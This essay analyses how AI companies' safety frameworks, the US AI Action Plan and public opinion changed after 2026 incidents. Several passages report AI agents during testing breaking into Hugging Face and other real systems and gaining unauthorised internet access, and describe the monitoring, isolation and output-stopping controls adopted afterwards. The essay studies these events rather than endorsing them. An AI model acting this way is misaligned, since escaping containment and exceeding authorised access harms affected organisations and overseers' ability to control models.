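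The Model Spec of 29 October is the only published rewrite of a governing document in the series. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, made controlling side effects a separate principle, and gave clearer instructions about what a model is authorised to do. It also removed most of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully behave as the document describes.

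By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was presenting the July incident as a source of lessons. The main lesson, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises it, is that a developer can't rely on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model. OpenAI said it had cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It also discussed a second incident, on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access without permission. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

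### Three explanations for the changes

The dates fit the theory that a crisis opens documents to revision, but they also coincide with OpenAI's announcements about Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which describes Astra as the first model it had placed at that level. Some of the changes may also have been under way before July.

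Some of what OpenAI did in August needed no change to the rules. The existing version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of plans for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. The company would probably have done this even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. The framework worked as its drafters intended, and counting the slowdown as a revision after a crisis would overstate the effect of the crisis.

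The monitoring and isolation rules look more like a response to the incident. OpenAI began pausing research runs immediately after the break-in, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. In August it made the new monitoring compulsory for every model at least as capable as Sol during training and evaluations that involve tools. Sol is an earlier model that OpenAI hadn't placed at the Critical level, so the break-in explains the rule's scope better than Astra's arrival at that level does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

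This also suggests why the framework needed rewriting. Its strictest safeguards during development start at the Critical level, and OpenAI hadn't placed any model there in July, so a model could do serious harm during testing before triggering them. Astra created a different problem, since OpenAI had written most of its Critical thresholds in 2023, when no model was close to them, and now had to apply them. Either development would have been a good reason to rewrite the document, and OpenAI mentioned both, along with rapid progress in its internal research.

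OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models improved. OpenAI's May 2026 governance document offers some support for this claim. In it, the company wrote that it would continue to use and "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, the same verb it used in August. But it gave no date or list of changes, and almost any company would say the same about a policy it intended to keep. The statement shows that OpenAI expected to revise the framework at some point, but gives little reason to think it would have announced a rewrite that summer without the breach.

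Planning is a better explanation for the new Model Spec. OpenAI said the five values were already in the document, and it had published the previous version only ten weeks earlier, on 18 August, the same day as the announcement about the framework. According to Infobae, that version added clarifications about teenagers and a section on the model's capabilities and limits. So the first new Model Spec after the break-in was largely about other subjects. The October version is more closely related to the incident, because agents that exceed their task need guidance on authorisation, side effects and human correction. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the update in that context. But a developer whose models were doing more work unsupervised would have had reason to add such guidance without any incident.

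The later changes have still more possible causes. OpenAI published its proposal on safety cases eight days after the September incident, and by November it was also under political pressure. The incidents seem to have quickly had a large effect on practice, but their effect on the wording of governing documents is harder to establish. Luca and his co-authors could compare states with and without a recent shooting, but there is no second OpenAI that developed Astra in 2026 without the break-in to use as a comparison.

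### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

Anthropic is the nearest thing to a comparison case. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during testing. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected. Meta disclosed an incident of its own in early August and blamed an error by an outside testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI's accident evidently led at least one other company to check its own records. This resembles what Birkland describes, since the event changed what people looked for as well as what they thought.

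Anthropic then made changes similar to some of OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Anthropic also delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

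Both companies tightened their practice after incidents and denied that the incidents fully explained the changes. They may be right, since each knows its own planning better than outsiders do. But a company facing lawsuits or regulation has an incentive to present a change as planned in advance, because a change made purely in response to an accident can look like an admission that earlier safeguards were inadequate. Their statements about motive are therefore weaker evidence than plans dated before the incidents would be.

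The comparison makes it less likely that Astra alone explains OpenAI's behaviour, because Anthropic paused risky work after its own incidents without Astra. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies compete for the same staff and customers, face the same politicians, and watch each other closely. Like most of OpenAI's changes, Anthropic's pauses and promises affected practice but did not in themselves amend its Responsible Scaling Policy.

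### Which outsiders gained a say

OpenAI said on 18 August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. At least two had worked with OpenAI before.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the project as a continuation of earlier joint research with OpenAI on such behaviour.
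- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two intend to test the company's monitoring as well. Two METR staff members had already helped to investigate the July incident.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment, and it hopes for a fuller assessment in 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

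A company has good reasons to choose assessors it already knows. They will see unreleased models, few organisations have the skills, and a company in a hurry doesn't have months to vet strangers. But the result resembles what Yackee found in US agencies, where people with private contacts did better than those who only sent a written comment. A crisis may make drafters more willing to hear from outsiders, but still mostly from those they already know.

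The assessors' role is also limited to inspection and reporting, and doesn't include drafting the rules. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff, may request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about internal models. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, accepts no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to the board committee that oversees safety, so they could influence a later revision of the framework.

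Apollo Research has similar restrictions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company which approves the investigators and chooses which staff they speak to is controlling an investigation into itself. Mowshowitz is more favourable about the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The criticism that the terms fall short of the pledge is fair, although the assessors' right to describe the limits of their access should help readers judge how far to trust their reports.

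METR's part in this is the best evidence that prepared text helped. In October it published proposals for how outside experts should assess a developer's models and monitoring. OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators and already had a relationship with METR, and about a month later it agreed to assessments on both subjects. It admitted in a footnote that the first would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It isn't possible to say how much the proposals contributed, because OpenAI might well have chosen METR without them.

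Pressure from governments also played a part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September that includes independent assessment of safety controls. California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Officials gained influence over what OpenAI did without having to persuade anyone at the company.

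Access changed little for writers OpenAI doesn't know. The company invited public comments on the values in the October Model Spec only after publishing them. The Preparedness Framework is a better target in principle, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework and still hasn't released the new version. But OpenAI didn't ask for proposals in that announcement, and it's unclear who would read one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

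### Agreements drafted before the crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in March 2026 that reforms after a crisis need agreements drafted beforehand. The international conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster are a useful test of this argument, because governments adopted them very quickly and the earlier texts are public.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders. The other sets out how states can request and provide help. The convention on notification came into force in October,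 unusually fast for a treaty.

The drafters built on years of earlier work. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, the agency convened experts on both subjects, and it published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on the exchange of information in 1985. These were voluntary because governments weren't willing to accept binding rules. Chernobyl made them willing, and in the summer of 1986 government experts met in Vienna and drew on the guidelines to draft both conventions in about four weeks.

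That supports Chatham House's argument about speed, but perhaps governments adopted both conventions quickly because the texts required fairly little of them, and would have done so even if the experts had needed a few more months. A state had to report an accident, but it didn't have to run its reactors more safely, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. One disaster is too little evidence to separate the effect of preparation from that of modest demands, but it suggests that a writer who wants a more demanding text shouldn't expect a finished draft to be enough.

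Preparation also helps people with bad proposals. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought before without success. Defenders of the law could argue that the attacks had shown the earlier objections to be wrong. That is sometimes a good argument, but it depends on whether the old proposal would have prevented the new harm, and a crisis leaves lawmakers little time to check.

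After July 2026, proposals came quickly from several sources. By 10 August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September, OpenAI promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the whole industry needed stronger standards. It proposed that governments require developers, the companies that host and deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. This may be good policy, because attackers exploit badly secured systems. But it spreads responsibility for a problem that began inside OpenAI across many other organisations, so legislators should hear from those organisations before copying the wording.

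On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limiting how far AI can exceed human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published the proposal a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of development, according to InfoCom.

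Perplexity is one detail that needs more time. Pachocki himself accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If a legislature put a perplexity threshold into law now, a company might exceed the limit without its perplexity figure showing it.

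## What does a change of leadership do to existing rules?

New leaders often reopen texts that their predecessors would have left alone. They can drop old wording without admitting a mistake, because they didn't write it, and some have promised to drop it. They also want early results. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who led the drafting of President Trump's AI plan in 2025, said the White House chief of staff plans about ten days ahead. New leaders also bring their own drafters, and Ball was one of them. He suspected that an administration becomes less open with age, as staff settle in and start to see people with new ideas as competition. But he admitted that he didn't really know, and he had served for only four months.

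These motives don't always lead to a rewrite. When President Biden took office in January 2021, he kept two executive orders on AI that Trump had signed, one on American leadership in AI and one on its use by federal agencies. Neither had been a major campaign issue, whereas the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's own order. A change of leaders may therefore matter mainly when the new leaders already object to a text.

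### Six months from repeal to Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Three days later he signed an order calling for an AI Action Plan. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that this order stated the new policy in one sentence. The plan's drafters therefore had a direction but little text to work from.

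| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump rescinds Biden's order |
| 23 January | Trump orders an Action Plan within 180 days |
| 6 February | The White House science office asks the public for comments |
| 15 March | The comment period ends |
| Mid-April | Ball joins the science office |
| 24 April | The White House publishes the comments |
| Late April or early May | Ball has a complete first draft |
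| May to July | Agencies and White House staff negotiate the details |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the plan |

Ball arrived a month after the comment period ended, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In the podcast *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he said that the first draft was complete by the end of April or early May, so he needed only two or three weeks. He told Statecraft that about three quarters of the final plan was already in place in late April. He could work this fast because he had done most of the research before he joined the government. In *Know Thyself*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he recalls starting the newsletter about 18 months before he left the White House in August. So he had been publishing ideas on AI policy for little more than a year when the head of the science office asked him to lead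 the drafting.

Ball concluded that the White House is a bad place to develop new ideas, and that staff have to arrive with theirs "fully baked". His case supports the argument for preparing text in advance, but it is unusual because the new leaders hired Ball, who had done the preparation himself.

The later negotiations changed the plan's details more than its structure. Ball sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, partly to avoid leaks and delay, and decided between conflicting requests. An outsider with a contact at the right agency could probably still have changed a recommendation in June, but it would have been too late to propose a different kind of plan.

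### Which comments reached the plan?

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) counts 10,068 published comments. About a week after the comments were published, the think tank IFP released a searchable database of their recommendations, hoping to help policymakers find good ideas. By then Ball's first draft was complete or nearly so, although officials had had the comments since March.

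IAPP compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan includes AI education and retraining, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry, all of which many organisations had asked for. It leaves out a federal privacy law, general guardrails for high-risk uses, and copyright. Copyright is the most striking omission, because nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised it. The plan also gives priority to subjects that few organisations had mentioned, such as "woke AI".

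Companies did well on energy, but they were asking for something Trump already wanted. He had declared a national energy emergency on his first day, before anyone could comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked for more energy, Just Security reports, and a co-director of the AI Now Institute complained that the plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". The R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said the plan met a recommendation it had submitted, according to MeriTalk, but the administration may already have agreed with it.

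Ball's own account is better evidence. He found a few comments extremely useful, such as specific, practical advice on power for data centres, a subject he still had to learn. Groups representing dairy farmers made him consider agriculture, but he left it out because he had too few proposals he was confident about. He also told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the White House had turned down great ideas from the comments to keep the plan short and focused.

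The change of government seems to have made AI policy easier for two groups to influence. People the new leaders trusted could help set the plan's direction. Strangers could improve details if they offered something specific that fitted that direction, but the thousands who asked for a different direction had no visible effect. This conclusion rests on one plan and largely on its drafter's memory, and he has some reason to describe the process as open.

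It's also unclear whether strangers did better than they would have under an established government. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines three earlier consultations on AI, in Australia, Colombia and the United States, none of which came soon after a change of government. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the structure of the draft. The US report on open models didn't show how comments influenced it. Australia did more, linking public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group on guardrails.

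### What the new administration removed and kept

Biden issued his executive order on AI almost three years into his presidency, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. A new president can repeal an executive order with a signature, but adding a safety provision requires wording that agencies can carry out. A promise to add rules can therefore take much longer to fulfil than a promise to repeal them. Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

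The Trump administration also cut less visible requirements. US agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, and *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) tracks the form they fill in. The form grew from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024, then shrank to 36 in 2025. Officials removed a question about whether a system can act without direct human involvement, and another about how the agency tells people that it is using AI. They also removed administrative questions, such as how long staff had waited for developer tools, so not every deletion was a loss to safety. The inventory requirement dates from an order Trump issued in December 2020 and has survived two changes of president.

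Other safeguards survived under new names. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI, but still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. The Action Plan supports research into understanding and controlling AI systems and calls for the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. Anthropic had asked for such testing in its comment. Carvão and colleagues describe the company as a notable exception in an industry that otherwise hardly argued for safety.

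A safety proposal apparently had a better chance if it also served a goal the administration already had. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends looking for such proposals, provided they really serve both goals. She suggests improving governments' ability to monitor AI capabilities and preparing for crises, while keeping more ambitious proposals ready for when political interest returns. That interest can change quickly. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone lists changes of government as only one possible reason for the shift, alongside competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

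### Plans written for the next president

The clearest case of text prepared for a change of leaders is *Mandate for Leadership*, a series by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Heritage gave the first edition to Ronald Reagan's transition team in November 1980 and published it as a book in January 1981. It had about 2,000 recommendations, arranged by department so that new officials could easily find those for their own. Heritage later claimed that the administration had adopted or begun about 60% of them within a year. In 2018 it claimed that Trump had embraced 64% of the 334 recommendations in its 2016 edition.

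These figures are weak evidence of influence. Heritage did the counting, and it had donors to impress. The count also gives a minor procedural change the same weight as a major tax cut. Most importantly, new presidents would have done many of these things anyway. Reagan had campaigned on large income tax cuts before Heritage delivered its book. The 64% figure for 2016 amounts to about 214 of 334 recommendations. If Trump would have carried out half of the 334, or 167, without the book, it made a difference to at most 47, or 14% of the total.

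Heritage published the next edition in April 2023, 19 months before the election, as part of Project 2025, which also recruited and trained potential staff. During the campaign Trump said he knew nothing about the project, but CNN found that 36 of the 53 executive actions from his first week (68%) resembled its proposals. Because the book is about 900 pages long, most of its proposals could still have not been acted on. A tracker run by volunteers put progress on the book's objectives at about half after a year. That measure is more relevant but still hard to interpret. For example, the book called for abolishing the Department of Education, and in March 2025 Trump ordered officials to begin closing it, but only Congress can abolish it.

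Trump's appointments are more convincing evidence than these percentages. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's own office, returned as head of the White House budget office. Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. Neither had to persuade someone else to read his chapter. But their appointments also make it hard to separate the effect of the text from that of the two men, who might have pursued the same policies without writing them down.

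The book was probably still useful for coordinating people who would later work in different departments. But publishing it so early also gave opponents time to prepare, and Democrats used it against Trump for much of the campaign.

### New people at the top of AI companies

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

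The Preparedness Framework followed a month later and gave the board the power to overturn management's decisions about safety. OpenAI had announced in October, before the crisis, that it was working on a policy of this kind. The new board's own changes came mostly in 2024. In March it adopted governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline. In May it set up a safety committee that included Altman, and by September he had left the committee and it had the authority to delay releases. But OpenAI also removed a safeguard that May when it disbanded its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The new leadership relied on a law firm's review of the crisis and didn't ask the public for proposals.

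Smaller staff changes can also affect a writer's access. Whether or not OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the people responsible for that work changed. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate leaders now cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. A writer who got to know either of them in the spring could have lost her contact on the framework just before OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. TNW also gives the case for the new arrangement, which is that a central team's warnings are easier to ignore than those of experts who work alongside the engineers.

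Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought in new owners but hardly changed who controls the company. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that they will have no voice in how the company is run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

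Investors without votes can still put pressure on the company. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money. It would also hurt employees who own shares and who, on Mowshowitz's reading, have a part in any decision to overrule the Trust. Listed companies also face lawsuits over misleading statements to investors, so Anthropic's lawyers now have another reason to question any firm promise in its safety framework.

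So far Anthropic has accepted some of these costs. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reports that he described the delays as costly, and that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. This goes further than Mowshowitz expected from the prospectus. He found there that Anthropic would take most steps to slow development only if the whole industry joined in. The founders' control may have made the decision easier, since shareholders could not vote them out. But this was a change of practice, so the next revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy will be a better test of what the new owners have changed.

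## How fast does public opinion on AI move, and what can writing add?

Polls in the United States now go back far enough to show how fast public opinion on AI changes. Attitudes to AI in general have mostly moved slowly, with one large exception in 2023, but the share of people who rank AI among the most important issues tripled in ten months. People who plan campaigns on AI usually expect public opinion to change over years, whereas a company can drop a policy within days of replacing its chief executive.

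### Five years of attitudes

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
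| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points in a little under five years, an average of roughly a quarter of a point per month. But 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by about 1.8 points per month. OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the December survey, and by the following summer news about it was hard to avoid. So attitudes can move quickly when a subject is new to most people, but concern has since stayed between 50% and 52% despite three more years of new models and public warnings.

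Opinion has changed more among young adults than in the national total. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. By June 2026 the figure was 55%, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults. People under 30 make up about a fifth of adults, so their change alone should have raised the national figure by two or three points. It didn't, which suggests that concern fell slightly among older people.

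The share of adults who think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority expected job losses, as in its polls over the previous year. General concern about AI differed little by party in June 2025, at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

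Regulation is closer to what most AI safety writers care about. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Navigator, a progressive polling group, had found 60% in favour of more in December 2025. Support was already similar across parties then, according to *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025). Overall support rose six points in ten months, or 0.6 points per month.

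Six points isn't much more than chance could produce. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so the true rise could be anywhere from two to ten points. Two polls also can't show when the change happened. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), demand for regulation held steady between a survey that ended in March and one that ran from 16 June to 19 July. If the rise between December and October was real, much of it may have come after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Support for regulation would then have risen by about two points per month for a short time, which isn't especially slow.

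On a narrower question, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, or three points per month. Most people probably hadn't thought about having a data centre near their home until companies started proposing them, so they had no settled view to change. Something similar may explain the jump in concern after ChatGPT was released.

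### How AI became a priority

Besides asking about regulation, Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October.

| Measure | Period | Change | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 2021 to June 2026 | 37% to 52% | 0.3 |
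| More concerned than excited | December 2022 to summer 2023 | 38% to 52% | 1.8 |
| Want more regulation of AI | December 2025 to October 2026 | 60% to 66% | 0.6 |
| Oppose data centres in their area | March to July 2026 | 49% to 61% | 3.0 |
| AI among top five issues | December 2025 to October 2026 | 7% to 21% | 1.4 |
| AI among top five issues | December 2025 to August 2026 | 7% to 11% | 0.5 |
| AI among top five issues | August to October 2026 | 11% to 21% | 5.0 |

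Over the ten months, salience rose a little more than twice as fast as support for regulation in percentage points per month. That measure understates the contrast, because the same rise in points is proportionally much larger from 7% than from 60%. The odds that a respondent put AI in the top five more than tripled, from about 1:13 to about 1:4, while the odds that a respondent wanted more regulation rose by less than a third.

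But until August, salience rose by only about half a point per month, no faster on average than support for regulation. It then rose ten times as quickly. A writer looking at these figures in July would have seen nothing unusual, but there was an earlier sign elsewhere. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI only 30th of 40 issues in March but found its importance growing faster than that of any other issue. The firm produced it with the climate campaign America Is All In, which has an interest in showing that data centres worry voters.

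The July incident is an obvious explanation for the later acceleration, but the midterm election campaign was under way at the same time. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site, counts 659 Democratic election advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none from 2020 to 2024. Politicians may have been responding to public concern, adding to it, or both. The monthly polls can't separate these effects or show how salient AI will remain now that the campaign is over.

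Even how much AI seems to matter to people depends heavily on the question. When people picked their top five issues, 21% included AI, about level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Yet in November's exit polls, according to Ynet, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their vote. The difference doesn't show a 35-point jump in a month, because people can agree that an issue mattered to them without placing it in their top five, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which are a local planning dispute.

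Other polls from September 2026 show where public opinion stands but not how fast it is changing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Labow gives no earlier results for these questions.

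A week before, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had surveyed 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Respondents generally wanted to slow development rather than stop it, partly because they thought the US had to compete with China. CBS News compares only the worry about jobs with its earlier polls, so the other answers may not be a reaction to that summer's accidents. For example, 64% said that AI was moving too fast, but perhaps as many would have said so in the spring.

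### Why opinion can stay still or jump

The standard evidence for stable opinion is Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand questions that American pollsters had repeated in the same words over about half a century, and found no significant change in the answers to more than half of them. When opinion did change quickly, they could usually identify events or new information that gave people a reason to reconsider.

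Page and Shapiro called a change abrupt if it happened at 10 or more points per year. By that standard, concern rose abruptly after ChatGPT, at about 21 points per year, and opinion on local data centres changed even faster. Support for regulation rose gradually, at about seven points per year. Their work therefore supports the limited claim that most attitudes stay the same most of the time and the exceptions tend to follow news, not the broader claim that public opinion moves slowly.

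Christopher Wlezien (1995) showed how poll answers can change even though nobody's underlying preference does. In his thermostat model, people compare the policy they want with the policy they think they have:

demand for more regulation = preferred level − current level

Suppose a voter wants AI regulation at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and thinks it is at 4. She tells a pollster that she wants more. If a new law raises it to 7, she says she wants less, although she still prefers 6. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and some kinds of social spending.

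The thermostatic model gives another explanation for the six-point rise in support for AI regulation. Federal policy became looser in 2025, and some people may have wanted more regulation because they thought there was less of it. More capable AI could also have raised the level of regulation people preferred. Either change could have increased support without any writer persuading anyone. Under the model, demand for regulation should also fall after a campaign wins a strong law, and that fall wouldn't prove that people had stopped caring. But the model applies only if people notice policy, and few voters follow AI rules closely, so the effect may be small.

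The best-known theory of salience is the "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that something can be done. As they gradually realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, whether or not anyone has solved the problem, and the issue then gets only occasional bursts of attention.

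If AI follows the cycle, the 21% in October could be close to a peak. However, Downs thought the cycle most likely for problems that don't trouble most people in their daily lives. AI might keep people's attention for longer if they lose jobs to it or live near a data centre. The theory also has no timetable, so it could fit either a fall or a further rise next year. Repeating the top-five question in spring 2027, with no national election close, would at least show how much of the increase lasted beyond the campaign.

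### What an article does to its readers

Polls can't isolate the effect of writing, because writers and the public react to the same events. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared pairs of identical poll questions with the television news broadcast between them, and found that the news predicted changes in opinion, particularly when it featured experts and commentators. But a commentator who speaks just before opinion shifts may be reacting to the same events as the public. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read.

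The most useful experiment for an essayist is in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person received either nothing or one of five real newspaper opinion pieces, all making libertarian arguments on subjects such as a flat tax or the benefits of Wall Street. Everyone answered questions on all five subjects immediately afterwards, and again after 10 and 30 days without being shown the article a second time.

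Readers moved towards the writer's position by 0.4 to 0.9 points on seven-point scales. The researchers also set a cutoff at the control group's median opinion, so that 50% of that group counted as agreeing with the writer. Among people who had read the relevant article, about 70% did. The articles had hardly any effect on opinions about subjects they didn't discuss, so people were responding to the particular argument. Democrats moved less than Republicans, but still towards the views of these libertarian writers.

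Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other policy professionals, using four of the articles. Agreement rose by 12 points. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, the average effect was 0.28 standard deviations among the professionals and 0.52 in the larger public sample. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions differ within a group.) People who draft laws or company frameworks resemble the professionals more than paid survey-takers, so a writer should probably expect about half as much movement from them as from the public. Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers started with more than 32,000 email addresses and the people who replied may have been unusually willing to consider an argument.

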